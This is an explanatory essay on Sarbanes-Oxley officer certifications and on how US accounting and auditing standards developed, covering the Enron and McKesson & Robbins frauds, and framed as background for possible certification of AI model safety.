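# How accounting standards and internal control frameworks matured before Sarbanes-Oxley certification, and what that implies for certifying AI safety

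## What does a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate say, and what does it rely on?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US federal law of July 30, 2002, governs how public companies report their finances and how accountants check those reports. It applies to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' disclosures. Each company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a personal certificate for every quarterly and annual report. Certification here means a signed statement by a named person that a report or system meets a stated description, with legal consequences if the statement is false. Lawmakers could similarly require an executive at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, to certify a model's safety. Whether such a signature would mean much depends on what gives the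 financial one its meaning, which is mostly rules and definitions that other people wrote and that are not in the certificate itself.

The collapses of Enron and WorldCom prompted the Act. Enron, an energy trader, had used accounting rules to keep debt out of its published accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made it look profitable, and it went bankrupt within a month.

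### The certificate under section 302

Congress gave the SEC 30 days to turn section 302 of the Act into a rule. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), an officer may not change the wording of the certificate, even where the change looks trivial, or have someone else sign under a power of attorney. The certificate in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) has five numbered paragraphs, and each officer signs a separate copy.

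| Paragraph | What the officer states | Where the key words get their meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I have reviewed this report. | Ordinary English |
| 2 | As far as I know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing material that would make it misleading. | Court decisions on what "material" means |
| 3 | As far as I know, the financial statements and other financial information fairly present the company's condition, results and cash flows. | Accounting principles, plus an SEC reading that goes beyond them |
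| 4 | My fellow signer and I are responsible for the company's controls. We designed them or supervised the design, evaluated the controls over disclosure, and reported material changes in the controls over financial reporting. | SEC definitions, which in turn refer to accounting principles |
| 5 | We have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious faults in the controls over financial reporting, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls. | Auditing standards, which grade the faults |

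The officer certifies that the report is accurate and the accounts are fairly presented only as far as he or she knows. An executive deceived by staff has therefore not certified falsely on those points. The statements about controls have no such limit, because they concern what the officer did or failed to do, including designing controls so that important information reaches the people who sign. An executive who has also certified those controls has less room to plead ignorance.

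The certificate's meaning depends heavily on the word "material." The SEC took the word from existing disclosure law and cited two Supreme Court decisions, *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Under those decisions, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, or would think that it significantly changed the total mix of available information. The test sets no percentage threshold, so the size of a sum doesn't settle whether it is material. At a company earning $5 billion a year, a $50,000 bookkeeping error would normally be immaterial, but a $50,000 bribe paid by the finance chief might well be material, because it would give investors reason to distrust the person who signs the accounts.

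The phrase "fairly present" relies on generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules US companies use to measure and present their finances. GAAP determines, for example, when a sale counts as revenue and which obligations a company must list as debts. GAAP's standard setter, the body with recognized authority to write and update these rules, is now the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

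In the SEC's view, officers vouch for more than compliance with GAAP. They also vouch that the company chose suitable accounting policies, that the disclosures reasonably reflect the underlying transactions, and that investors have whatever else they need for a materially complete picture. The SEC cited *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 appeals court decision, as showing that accounts can follow GAAP and still violate the antifraud laws. Following the accounting rules is therefore not enough of a defense for an officer accused of misleading investors. But this wider duty still depends on those rules. Unless someone has already worked out what a suitable policy for recording revenue looks like, no one can judge whether a company chose one, and "fairly present" would mean only the signer's opinion of his own company.

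An independent accountant also audits the financial statements in the annual report, examining them and giving an opinion on whether they fairly present the company's finances under GAAP. Auditors follow generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) on how to work and report. They aim for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. They test samples instead of every transaction, so they will miss some errors. The officer's certificate does not mention the auditor's opinion and does not depend on it. In practice, though, an executive at a company with millions of transactions has little to rely on besides the audit and the company's own controls.

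Internal control is the general name for the processes that help a company meet its goals for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Officers certify two narrower kinds of control. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) defines internal control over financial reporting as a process meant to give reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable and follow GAAP. This includes keeping accurate records, and preventing or promptly catching any unauthorized use of assets that could materially affect the accounts. Disclosure controls and procedures are meant to ensure that anything the company must disclose, financial or not, reaches its managers and appears in its filings on time. The two overlap heavily. A rule that two people must sign every check belongs to control over financial reporting, because it protects assets, but a company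 could reasonably leave it out of its disclosure controls. A system for telling headquarters about a new regulatory risk at a factory may be a disclosure control even if it doesn't affect the accounting records.

The officers must evaluate the disclosure controls every quarter and publish a conclusion about whether they are effective. The SEC coined and defined the term "disclosure controls and procedures" in 2002 but prescribed no method for the evaluation, so officers have no common standard for judging effectiveness. The SEC expected each company to develop a process that suited its business, and recommended a committee to decide what was material.

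The duty to report faults in controls is much better defined, because auditors had already graded those faults by severity. Under the auditing standard that the SEC adopted for the purpose, a material weakness is a fault that leaves more than a relatively low risk that employees will miss a material misstatement in their normal work. A significant deficiency is a lesser fault of the same kind, and several together can amount to a material weakness. Judging the risk of a material misstatement requires both GAAP, which determines what counts as a misstatement, and the courts' test for what counts as material. Officers must also tell the auditors and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts and the audit) about any fraud, however small the sum, that involves management or employees with a significant role in the controls.

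Section 302 created no new crime. According to the SEC, an officer who signs a false certificate may face SEC action under the reporting provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and suits by both the SEC and private investors under the Act's antifraud provision. The SEC added that officers who signed company reports were already liable for them under the Act. By the SEC's account, then, the certificate changed what an officer had to do before signing more than it changed who was liable.

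### The criminal certificate under section 906

The prison terms come from a different certificate, required by section 1350 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which section 906 added to the federal criminal code. With each periodic report that contains financial statements, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must certify in writing that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of the 1934 Act, and that its information fairly presents the company's financial condition and results in all material respects. vLex's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* reproduces the quoted wording.

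This certificate is shorter than the one under section 302, and Congress left out the qualifier "based on my knowledge." The officer's state of mind matters only for the penalties, so an executive who signs a defective report in good faith has signed something untrue but has committed no crime under this section.

The statute, quoted in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, sets two tiers of penalty. An officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it does not meet the section's requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. An officer who "willfully" certifies a report, again knowing that it falls short, faces a fine of up to $5 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. Prosecutors must therefore prove knowledge in either case, and carelessness is not enough.

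Section 1350 doubles the maximum sentence for an officer who certifies "willfully" as well as knowingly, but it doesn't define "willfully". In the everyday sense of the word, it is hard to see how an executive could sign a report he knows to be defective without doing so willfully. In federal criminal law, the word usually means that the offender also knew the conduct was unlawful. On that reading, the longer sentence would apply only to an officer who knew both that the accounts were wrong and that signing for them broke the law. But courts have read the word differently in different statutes.

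The SEC also treats the two certificates differently. Companies file the section 302 certificate as part of the report but only "furnish" the criminal one under section 906, because the statute says that it must "accompany" the report. Furnishing keeps the criminal certificate outside section 18, one of the 1934 Act's civil liability provisions. It also keeps the certificate from automatically becoming part of the documents a company uses to sell new securities, which carry stricter liability. One group of commenters wanted the criminal certificates kept confidential because they feared that plaintiffs would base new claims on them. The SEC made them public anyway, reasoning that civil liability already existed under section 302 and that a signed original would preserve evidence for a prosecution.

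Section 906 adds almost nothing to the standards that define what officers are certifying. To prove that an officer knew a report did not fairly present the company's finances, a prosecutor must first use GAAP and materiality to show that it did not, just as in a civil case.

### Reports on controls under section 404

Section 404 applies only to the annual report. Officers take responsibility for internal control over financial reporting in the section 302 certificate, but section 404(a) also requires management to assess whether those controls were effective at the end of the financial year and to publish its conclusion. Under the SEC's rules, management must state directly whether the controls are effective, and saying that nothing has come to its attention is not enough. It must disclose every material weakness it finds, and it cannot conclude that the controls are effective if there is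 even one. Management must also keep evidence of how it designed and tested the controls, and asking employees whether the controls work is generally not enough.

A certificate about internal controls means little without criteria for judging them, which the SEC's first proposal lacked. The SEC had proposed to define internal control by reference to an auditing standard. Of the 25 commenters who addressed the definition, 14 opposed it. Several objected that the standard helped auditors take controls into account when planning an audit but gave managers no way to decide whether controls were effective. Committees of the American Bar Association argued that companies could not carry out the rule effectively without such criteria.

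The SEC gave way, and its final rule requires management to use a suitable framework and name it in its report. The framework must be free from bias, allow reasonably consistent measurement, include everything that would change the conclusion, and be relevant to financial reporting. It must also come from a body that followed due process, including broad public comment. The SEC did not have to write one, because the 1992 COSO framework, sponsored by five US accounting and finance bodies, met these tests. It defines internal control and gives criteria for judging it. The comment letters are fairly direct evidence that people facing a duty to report on controls saw the lack of a standard as a practical obstacle, though the writers also had reasons to want an easier rule.

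Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to, and report on, management's assessment, following standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act created the PCAOB to write rules for auditors of public companies and to inspect them.

People disagree about how much investors can learn about a company's accounts from the verdict on its controls. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Cunningham (2025) argued that a company can have weak controls and correct numbers, or good controls and a material error. He cited figures from the Center for Audit Quality, a body that speaks for the audit profession. Between 2013 and 2022, only 8 to 26 percent of the controls reports that came before a material restatement had identified the relevant problem, while 50 to 60 percent identified it only afterward. The reports therefore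 gave poor early warning, but the figures cover only companies that restated, so they leave out any company that found a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate. They are better evidence for distrusting a clean controls report than for Cunningham's larger complaint that work on controls distracts from getting the numbers right.

The auditor's half of section 404, the attestation, is also the part that applies to the fewest companies. A majority of public companies are already exempt from it, mostly because of their size. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to limit it to companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands for two consecutive years, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The current threshold for the largest class of company is $700 million. The SEC estimates that the change would newly exempt 26.7 percent of registered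 companies from the attestation, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Georgiev (2026), a law professor writing to the SEC, doubted that Congress had authorized it to exempt so many.

Management at the exempt companies would still assess internal controls, and auditors would still audit the financial statements, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Executives would still judge the controls against a published framework, but no auditor would have to report on whether their judgment was correct.

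## How did the United States come to have generally accepted accounting principles?

Congress made companies and their accountants liable for false accounts before American accountants had agreed on how to prepare accounts. The *Securities Act of 1933*, passed that May, required companies selling new securities to the public to file financial statements certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and covered companies whose shares already traded on an exchange. The 1934 Act did not itself require audits of those companies, but it let the SEC require them, which the SEC did from the start. The SEC later explained in *Accounting Series Release No. 079* that Congress had required independent certification in some securities laws and given the power to require it in others.

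Investors who lost money on a misleading registration statement could sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed it and the accountant, although the accountant was liable only for the part he had certified. Anyone who willfully made a false statement could be imprisoned for up to five years under the 1933 Act and up to two under the 1934 Act.

Courts had few written rules for judging accounts. The SEC Historical Society describes "precious little authoritative GAAP" at the time, and no body that regularly issued any. In 1909 one accountant had complained that lawyers had to follow the Supreme Court, while each accountant was left "to be a law unto himself." The Federal Reserve published accounting guidance in 1917 and revised it in 1929, but the guidance left most choices of method to professional judgment.

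At first, few companies sold securities under the new law. In *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967), Carman Blough, the SEC's first chief accountant, blamed both fear of the law's penalties and a sluggish market. He saw this closely, but the Depression makes it hard to tell how much of the shortfall was due to fear.

About 2,500 listed companies had to register by July 1935 or lose their listings. More than 600 of them at first refused to make public their sales and cost of goods sold, but the SEC held hearings and overruled them. The filings showed how differently companies kept their books. Anyone could buy copies at ten cents a page, and analysts, bankers and journalists were soon comparing companies and arguing about the differences. Blough attributed much of the later pressure for common principles to those arguments. If he is right, the duty to file came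 before the rules and helped to produce them.

### Five principles and a free choice of method

Accountants had begun negotiating over rules before either Act passed. In 1932 a committee of their national body, the American Institute of Accountants, started writing to the New York Stock Exchange about how listed companies should report. George O. May, senior partner of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, led the committee. The Institute published the letters as *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934).

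May's committee described the central problem of accounting as how to treat money spent this year to earn profits in later years. Everyone agreed that a company should charge the cost of a factory against its profits over the factory's useful life. But companies could divide up the cost in several respectable ways, and the method could change the charge for a single year by 100 percent or more. The method of valuing unsold goods often determined whether a company showed a profit or a loss.

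The committee saw two remedies. It preferred to let each company choose its own accounting methods within broad limits, provided that the company disclosed them and kept to them from year to year. It argued that an investor need not care much which depreciation method a company used if he knew what it was and knew that it had not changed. The other remedy was for an authority to choose detailed methods and bind every company to them, as regulators had largely done for railroads. The committee thought the case against doing this for ordinary industrial companies was overwhelming.

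That argument works well for someone following one company over time, but it is much weaker for someone choosing between two companies that use different methods. Accountants argued about this for the next forty years.

The broad limits came to five principles:

1. A company should not count a profit until it has realized it, normally by making a sale.
2. It should not charge ordinary costs to capital surplus (roughly, money from shareholders beyond the face value of their shares) to make its income look better.
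3. When it buys another company, the profits that company earned before the purchase do not become the buyer's own earnings.
4. If it holds its own shares, the dividends on them are not income.
5. It must show debts owed to it by its officers, employees and affiliates separately from other debts.

These rules barred some familiar abuses but did not settle how fast to depreciate a factory. In January 1933 the Exchange sent them to the presidents of listed companies and asked for letters from their auditors saying whether the companies' accounting conflicted with any of the rules. By October its listing committee reported very general acceptance. In 1934 the Institute's members voted to adopt six rules, the only ones that bound them for decades, according to *The Accounting Principles Board and Differences and Inconsistencies in Accounting Practice*, a 1965 review by Sprouse, an accounting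 professor, and Vagts, a law professor.

The letters also changed what an accountant certified. Blough (1937) recalled in *Accountants' Certificates* that the SEC's first rule required the accountant to state that he believed, after reasonable investigation, that the statements were true and omitted nothing material. May's committee proposed that the accountant instead give an opinion on whether the accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting." The SEC dropped its own wording and asked for an opinion on the statements and the accounting principles behind them. This was more realistic for an outsider who tests samples. But it made the certificate depend on principles that were mostly still unwritten, and in 1937 Blough also published examples of how widely accountants disagreed about what they were.

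### The SEC's test of 1938

When respected accountants followed opposite methods, Blough said in 1937, his staff at the SEC hesitated to insist on the one they thought best. In many cases they let a company keep its figures even though they believed its method was improper, as long as it disclosed what it had done.

Two of the commissioners, both lawyers, wanted the SEC to write the principles itself. Blough opposed them, because he thought accountants who dealt with the problems every day would do it better. But he also warned the Institute in the fall of 1937 that the SEC would act if the profession did not. The Commission settled the matter in April 1938 with a short policy statement, Accounting Series Release No. 4, which worked as follows:

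- If a company used a principle without "substantial authoritative support," the SEC would presume that its accounts were misleading, and no footnote could cure them.
- If the SEC disagreed with a principle that did have such support, it would accept disclosure in place of a correction.
- If the SEC or its chief accountant had already published a contrary position, the company had to correct the accounts even if its principle had support.

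The SEC thus kept final authority over accounting principles but left others to write most of them. The weak point was that the SEC did not define "substantial authoritative support." As late as 1965, the Institute's former research director listed sources of such support that included common business practice, the views of stock exchanges and bankers, regulators' rulings, textbooks, articles and expert testimony. Sprouse and Vagts remarked that with so many sources, almost any practice would have some support, and the auditor had to decide whether it was substantial.

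### The Committee on Accounting Procedure, 1939 to 1959

The SEC's test gave the large accounting firms a reason to cooperate. According to Blough, partners from several firms reasoned that if they all adopted the same principles, the SEC would accept them as having authoritative support. The partners soon decided that a committee of the Institute would have more authority, and their firms paid for its first years. The enlarged Committee on Accounting Procedure began issuing bulletins in 1939.

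The committee had 21 members by Blough's count and 22 according to the SEC Historical Society's *Committee on Accounting Procedure*. Nearly all were practicing accountants, and a few were professors. The Institute never appointed anyone from industry (Zeff 2001, *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program*). A bulletin needed the votes of two-thirds of the members.

At its first meeting, the committee considered writing a comprehensive statement of principles. Members thought this might take five years, and they feared the SEC would lose patience and make its own rules in the meantime. So they took up the most pressing disputes one at a time, which they called putting out "brush fires." Over twenty years, the committee issued 51 bulletins.

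Institute members did not have to follow the bulletins, whose authority rested on their "general acceptability." But a company or auditor that departed from a bulletin had to justify the departure, and Zeff writes that the SEC's accounting staff tended to enforce the bulletins. Most of the committee's power therefore came from the SEC.

In Zeff's judgment, the committee's main failure was refusing to make hard choices. Members were reluctant to declare a method improper once it had won some acceptance, and the bulletins often allowed two or more treatments of the same transaction. This reflected a disagreement among the largest firms. Arthur Andersen & Co. wanted companies to use uniform methods, while Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells thought each company's managers should choose what suited their circumstances, much as May's committee had proposed in 1932. Blough complained that members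 sometimes had to make the wording vague to get a two-thirds majority. In his experience, companies ignored vague bulletins but usually followed clear ones almost at once.

Leonard Spacek, Arthur Andersen's managing partner, said publicly in 1957 that the committee had yielded to pressure from industry. The Institute appointed a panel, which cleared the Institute's committees within six weeks. The Institute's leaders then tried to expel Spacek but failed. Later that year, the Institute's new president appointed him to the group that would design a replacement for the committee he had criticized.

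### The Accounting Principles Board, 1959 to 1973

That group hoped that accountants who could not agree on particular methods might agree on fundamentals. The new Accounting Principles Board was to commission research on the basic assumptions of accounting, derive broad principles from them, and base its later opinions on those principles. It began with 18 members and grew to 21. Each of the "big eight" accounting firms had a seat, as did a few company executives and professors. Members still served part-time, and decisions still needed a two-thirds vote.

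The plan failed within three years. *Evolution of the conceptual framework for business enterprises in the United States* (Zeff, 1999) describes two studies that the Board received in 1961 and 1962. The second, by Robert Sprouse and Maurice Moonitz, recommended valuing factories and unsold goods at their current replacement cost instead of what the company had paid. The SEC had opposed anything like this since its first cases. During the 1920s companies had often used doubtful appraisals to raise the stated value of their property, and an early commissioner who had investigated the practice at electric and gas holding companies persuaded his colleagues to forbid it. Three past and present SEC chief accountants were among the study's sternest critics. The Board called both studies "too radically different" from existing principles to accept, and went back to settling one problem at a time.

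Sprouse was therefore not a neutral judge when he and Vagts reviewed the Board in 1965, but their main point is hard to dispute. The Board had to rule on what counted as income, an asset or a debt without having agreed on what these terms meant. Its rulings also had little authority, as a tax break soon showed.

### The investment credit

In 1962 Congress created the investment credit to encourage companies to buy new equipment. A company could subtract 7 percent of the cost of a new machine from its tax bill, so a $100,000 machine saved it $7,000. If the machine would last ten years, when should the company report the saving?

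One view was that Congress had cut the company's taxes, so the saving belonged in profit for the year it bought the machine. The other view was that the credit made the machine cheaper. Supporters of this view argued that a company earns nothing by buying a machine, so it should spread the benefit over the ten years of use, at $700 a year.

The 1962 law also required a company to subtract the credit from the cost it could deduct from its taxable income in later years. The company would lose $7,000 of deductions over the machine's life, and at the 52 percent tax rate it would pay $3,640 more in tax. Only the remaining $3,360, or 48 percent of the credit, was a lasting gain. Some accountants therefore favored a "48–52 percent" method, in which the company reported $3,360 of profit at once and set aside $3,640 for the later taxes. Congress repealed the requirement in 1964, after which the whole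 $7,000 was a lasting gain.

| Rule and method | Added to after-tax profit in year 1 | Added in each of years 2 to 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 law, benefit spread | $336 ($700 less $364 of extra tax) | $336 | $3,360 |
| 1962 law, 48–52 percent method | $3,360 | $0 | $3,360 |
| 1964 law, benefit spread | $700 | $700 | $7,000 |
| 1964 law, all taken at once | $7,000 | $0 | $7,000 |

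Under each law, the choice of method did not change the cash or the ten-year total, but it changed the effect on first-year profit by a factor of ten. That difference mattered a good deal to an executive about to publish results.

The Board voted 14 to 6 for spreading the benefit in December 1962, in its second opinion. Members from four of the big eight firms voted against it, and three of those firms announced that they would not follow the opinion, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*. Businesses and government officials also protested, arguing that companies would have less reason to invest if they could not show the benefit immediately. The tax saving was the same either way, so they were in effect arguing that managers would buy machines partly to improve their reported profits.

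A month later the SEC undercut the Board in *Accounting Series Release No. 096*. Barr (1963), in *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements*, reports that the SEC accepted spreading or the 48–52 percent method. It allowed companies to take the full credit at once only in regulated industries, such as utilities, where their own regulator authorized or required it. So in 1963 an ordinary manufacturer could report $3,360 immediately on the $100,000 machine, but not the full $7,000. Histories usually say that the SEC accepted both spreading and immediate recognition, without this restriction, but Barr is the better witness because he was the SEC's chief accountant at the time.

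This was still enough to defeat the Board. By June 1963 Barr knew of only one audit report that objected to a company's departure from the opinion. In March 1964 the Board conceded that the opinion had not won enough acceptance to be effective. It still preferred spreading but now accepted immediate recognition as well. Spacek, by then a member, dissented, calling this "accounting of the type that precipitated the 1929 financial crisis."

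The defeat led the Institute to strengthen the Board's opinions. From October 1964 it treated them as having substantial authoritative support by definition. Other methods could have such support too, but an auditor who accepted one that conflicted with an opinion had to make sure readers learned of the departure. The Institute applied the same rule to the old bulletins and asked the Board to revise or withdraw any that were out of date. Short of time, the Board mostly accepted whatever companies were doing. For the leftover costs of refinanced bonds, for example, the old committee had called one method preferable, another acceptable and a third unacceptable, but the Board accepted all three.

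When Congress restored the investment credit in 1971, the Board tried again to require a single method. This time Congress overruled it by statute. The *Revenue Act of 1971* let companies choose how to account for the credit in reports made to federal agencies or subject to their jurisdiction, but they had to disclose their method and use it in all such reports unless the Treasury agreed to a change. Congress thus wrote into law, for this one item, the arrangement that May's committee had proposed in 1932.

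The Board issued 31 opinions before it closed in 1973. A bitter fight over how to account for mergers had damaged it further, and in 1971 the Institute asked a panel led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, to design something better. How much the Board was to blame for its failure is debatable. Sprouse and Vagts thought anyone would struggle to impose a single method where none was clearly superior. But the Board's structure made this worse, because its members went back to firms whose clients wanted a particular answer.

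### The Financial Accounting Standards Board

The panel recommended the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which opened in 1973. Its seven members were full-time and paid, and they had to leave their previous employers. A separate foundation appointed them and raised the board's funding. Auditing experience still mattered, but members also came from industry, universities and government.

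The FASB's standards were also much harder to ignore. The Institute's ethics code now barred auditors from saying that accounts followed GAAP if they departed materially from a FASB standard, except in the unusual case where following it would make the accounts misleading. In December 1973 the SEC announced that it would treat FASB standards as having substantial authoritative support and contrary practices as having none. An accounting firm could no longer vote against a standard, ignore it, and cite its own practice as authority, which is how the investment credit opinion had been defeated.

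Zeff (2021), in *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting*, credits the FASB's independence and resources with winning the SEC's respect. Its two predecessors had been part-time bodies with small staffs, and the SEC had constantly intervened in their work. Between 1978 and 1985 the FASB also published six statements of basic concepts, including definitions of assets and liabilities, and so finished, if imperfectly, a project that both predecessors had given up on. In 1999, Zeff was unsure how much these statements had influenced the actual standards.

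From the 1990s, companies that lost at the FASB increasingly turned to Congress. In 1993 the FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave employees as a cost. Technology companies objected fiercely, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the proposal. The FASB retreated and let companies put the figure in a footnote. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) describes 35 episodes of such lobbying since the 1940s in the United States, in Britain and at the international standard setter. The FASB survived partly because it sometimes gave way. Even so, by the end of 2001 it had issued 144 numbered standards and many interpretations.

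### Enron and the 3 percent test

Enron kept its accounts under this mature rulebook. Many of its accounting problems involved special-purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task, such as owning one group of assets. Enron had to consolidate any such entity it controlled, which meant adding the entity's debts and losses to its own accounts. If an independent investor controlled the entity, Enron could usually leave out its debts and losses.

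Whoever owns most of an ordinary company's voting shares normally controls it. This test works badly for an entity financed almost entirely by debt. Around 1990, an FASB task force and the SEC's staff settled on a further condition for a sponsor to leave such an entity's debt off its own balance sheet. An independent outside investor had to control the entity and put in equity (an owner's investment, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything) worth at least 3 percent of its assets, and that equity had to stay at risk. An entity with $100 million of assets could have $3 million of outside equity and $97 million of debt, and its sponsor might show none of the debt. The SEC's staff had described 3 percent as a minimum that might be too low in some cases, but companies and auditors came to treat it as enough.

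Critics of detailed rules see this as an example of how such rules go wrong. When a rule sets a numerical limit, a clever adviser knows exactly what to design around. Something similar had already happened with leases. In 1964 the Accounting Principles Board listed circumstances that "tend to indicate" that a lease was really a purchase, which a company should report as a debt. Sprouse and Vagts predicted that such permissive wording would change little. In 1976 the FASB substituted numerical tests. Under one of them, a lease counted as a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90 percent of the property's value. Companies then wrote leases with payments worth just under 90 percent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the SEC to study whether accounting should rely more on principles, and in 2003 its staff concluded that numerical cutoffs and exceptions helped companies obey the wording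 of a standard while defeating its purpose. The staff recommended standards that state a clear objective and give enough detail to apply it, with few exceptions.

But Enron didn't obey the wording either. In 1997 it wanted to keep a partnership called JEDI out of its accounts after its outside partner, a California pension fund, sold its half for $383 million. The buyer was Chewco, a new entity that an Enron employee ran. Chewco needed about $11.5 million of genuine outside equity to meet the 3 percent test. A committee of Enron's directors, led by William Powers, reported in 2002 that nearly all of this money came from Barclays Bank as loans documented to look like equity. Even if the loans had counted as equity, Barclays had required $6.6 million of cash as collateral, so no more than about $4.9 million was at risk, or 1.3 percent of the total.

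Enron admitted in November 2001 that it should have consolidated Chewco and JEDI from 1997. The correction required no new accounting standard, and for 2000 alone it added $628 million to Enron's debts and removed $91 million from its profit.

Enron broke a much older kind of rule with its Raptor entities. It used them to claim protection against falls in the value of its investments, but that protection was backed largely by Enron's own stock. The Powers committee found that the arrangement kept almost $1 billion of losses out of reported earnings. Accountants had long held that a company cannot make a profit from the value of its own shares, and the fourth of the 1934 principles, on dividends, is an early and narrow version of that idea. Enron had also counted promises to pay for newly issued shares as an increase in its capital, an elementary mistake that accounted for about $1 billion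 of the correction it announced in the fall of 2001. Arthur Andersen, the firm that had campaigned for stricter principles under Spacek, was Enron's auditor and had approved the accounts.

The critics are still right about the 3 percent test itself. If Chewco had raised a real $11.5 million from an independent investor in control, Enron could have kept the same debts off its books while bearing most of the risk. The FASB evidently agreed, because in January 2003 it replaced the test for many such entities with one based on who stands to bear most of the losses or receive most of the gains. But Enron's two best-known failures are weak evidence for having fewer rules, since they show more directly that a company and its auditor could fail to apply the rules they had. Vaguer wording might also have made the Chewco failure harder to prove. The directors could compare a bank deposit with a required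 percentage. If the rule had required only a "substantial" outside investment, Enron could have argued that $4.9 million was substantial.

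## How did auditors come to have written standards?

Accounting rules govern what a company reports, and auditing standards govern how an outside accountant checks it. An accounting rule settles whether a company may value its unsold goods at cost, for example, but the auditor also needs some way to find out whether the goods exist. GAAP is not much help to a court deciding whether an auditor did the job properly, because a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden false entry and a careless one can approve accounts that happen to be right.

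In the 1930s auditors had little written guidance. The American Institute of Accountants had recommended some procedures in a 1936 bulletin, *Examination of Financial Statements*, but each auditor decided which of them a job needed. Two steps that now look basic were optional: watching a company count its stock, and writing to its customers to confirm that they owed what the books showed. *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference* (Foster and Strauch, 2009) reports that auditors before 1939 generally did not watch the count. They relied on written statements about the stock and argued that they weren't qualified to identify or measure the goods.

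Some auditors did both anyway, usually by arrangement with the client or because the case seemed to call for it. Respected accountants disagreed about how far an auditor's duty went on stock counts until a fraud at a drug company ended the argument.

### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

McKesson & Robbins was a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had been convicted of commercial fraud under his own name. In one earlier scheme, he had borrowed from banks against crates that supposedly held $370,000 of human hair for women's hairpieces. The crates actually held barbershop sweepings worth $250, according to Foster and Strauch. Three of his brothers helped him at McKesson, also under false names. One was assistant treasurer, one ran shipping and warehousing, and the third managed front companies from outside.

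The SEC summarized the scheme in a 1940 release, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). In its final form it worked like this:

1. McKesson pretended to buy crude drugs, the raw materials for medicines, from five Canadian suppliers, who were supposed to keep the goods in their own warehouses.
2. It pretended to sell the drugs abroad through an agent, W.W. Smith & Company. The foreign customers were real firms, but they had bought nothing of the kind.
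3. A Montreal "bank" called Manning & Company pretended to collect from the customers and pay the suppliers, so no real cash had to move.
4. The brother on the outside produced the letters and other paperwork, with a separate typewriter for each invented company.
5. McKesson's regular bookkeepers entered the transactions in the same records as the company's real business.

At the end of 1937 McKesson reported a little over $87 million of assets, of which about $19 million, or 22 percent, did not exist. The brothers had invented about $10 million of the $44 million of inventory, about $9 million of the $26 million that customers supposedly owed, and $75,000 in the bank. Fake sales of $18.2 million that year added $1.8 million to gross profit. Over the years McKesson had also paid out about $24.8 million in connection with the fake trade, and about $2.9 million of it never came back.

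Price Waterhouse had audited Coster's companies for 14 years, and the 1937 audit alone took 21,000 hours. According to a confidential letter from the American Institute of Accountants (1939) to its members, the auditors testified that they had compared stock lists with the stock records, and prices with invoices and trade journals. They said they had also received letters directly from the five suppliers confirming the goods held for McKesson, and had checked that customers paid their bills after the end of the year. Almost every document was forged, so they agreed with one another very well. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reports that a Price Waterhouse man, on first hearing the truth, called the department involved the best-run in the business.

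The auditors raised the question of writing to customers, but Coster asked them not to, and they decided it was unnecessary. The foreign accounts looked excellent, and W.W. Smith had guaranteed McKesson against losses up to $900,000. The guarantee covered only about a tenth of the invented debts, and W.W. Smith was itself one of the front companies. The customers were real firms, so letters sent to their true addresses would probably have exposed the sales as fake.

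Inspecting the stock would also have exposed the fraud, at least until the middle of 1935. Before then, the imaginary drugs were supposed to be in McKesson's own plant at Bridgeport, Connecticut, where an auditor could have gone to look for them. The auditors also distributed their time badly. They spent about 97 percent of their 21,000 hours on the parts of the company outside the fraud, which held about 70 percent of the reported assets. That left perhaps 630 hours for the other 30 percent.

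The fraud came to light in December 1938, and the SEC began hearings a month later. It heard 46 witnesses, including 12 accountants from other firms who testified as experts. The SEC concluded that the audits had substantially conformed to what the profession then considered mandatory. It found that the auditors had failed because they did the work without enough vigilance or curiosity, and passed over many circumstances that should have made them suspicious.

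Price Waterhouse replied that no practical audit could catch a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying. The SEC disagreed. It thought investors could expect an auditor to detect gross overstatements, even when executives had colluded to produce them. It wanted auditors to get more evidence from outside the company's records rather than check every transaction, because the same staff would only have looked at more of the same forgeries.

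The SEC's point about outside evidence is much stronger than the complaint about vigilance, because an auditor doesn't need unusual insight to notice that a warehouse has no drugs in it. That complaint relies partly on hindsight, and the SEC admitted that the auditors might have explained away many of the warning signs for a time.

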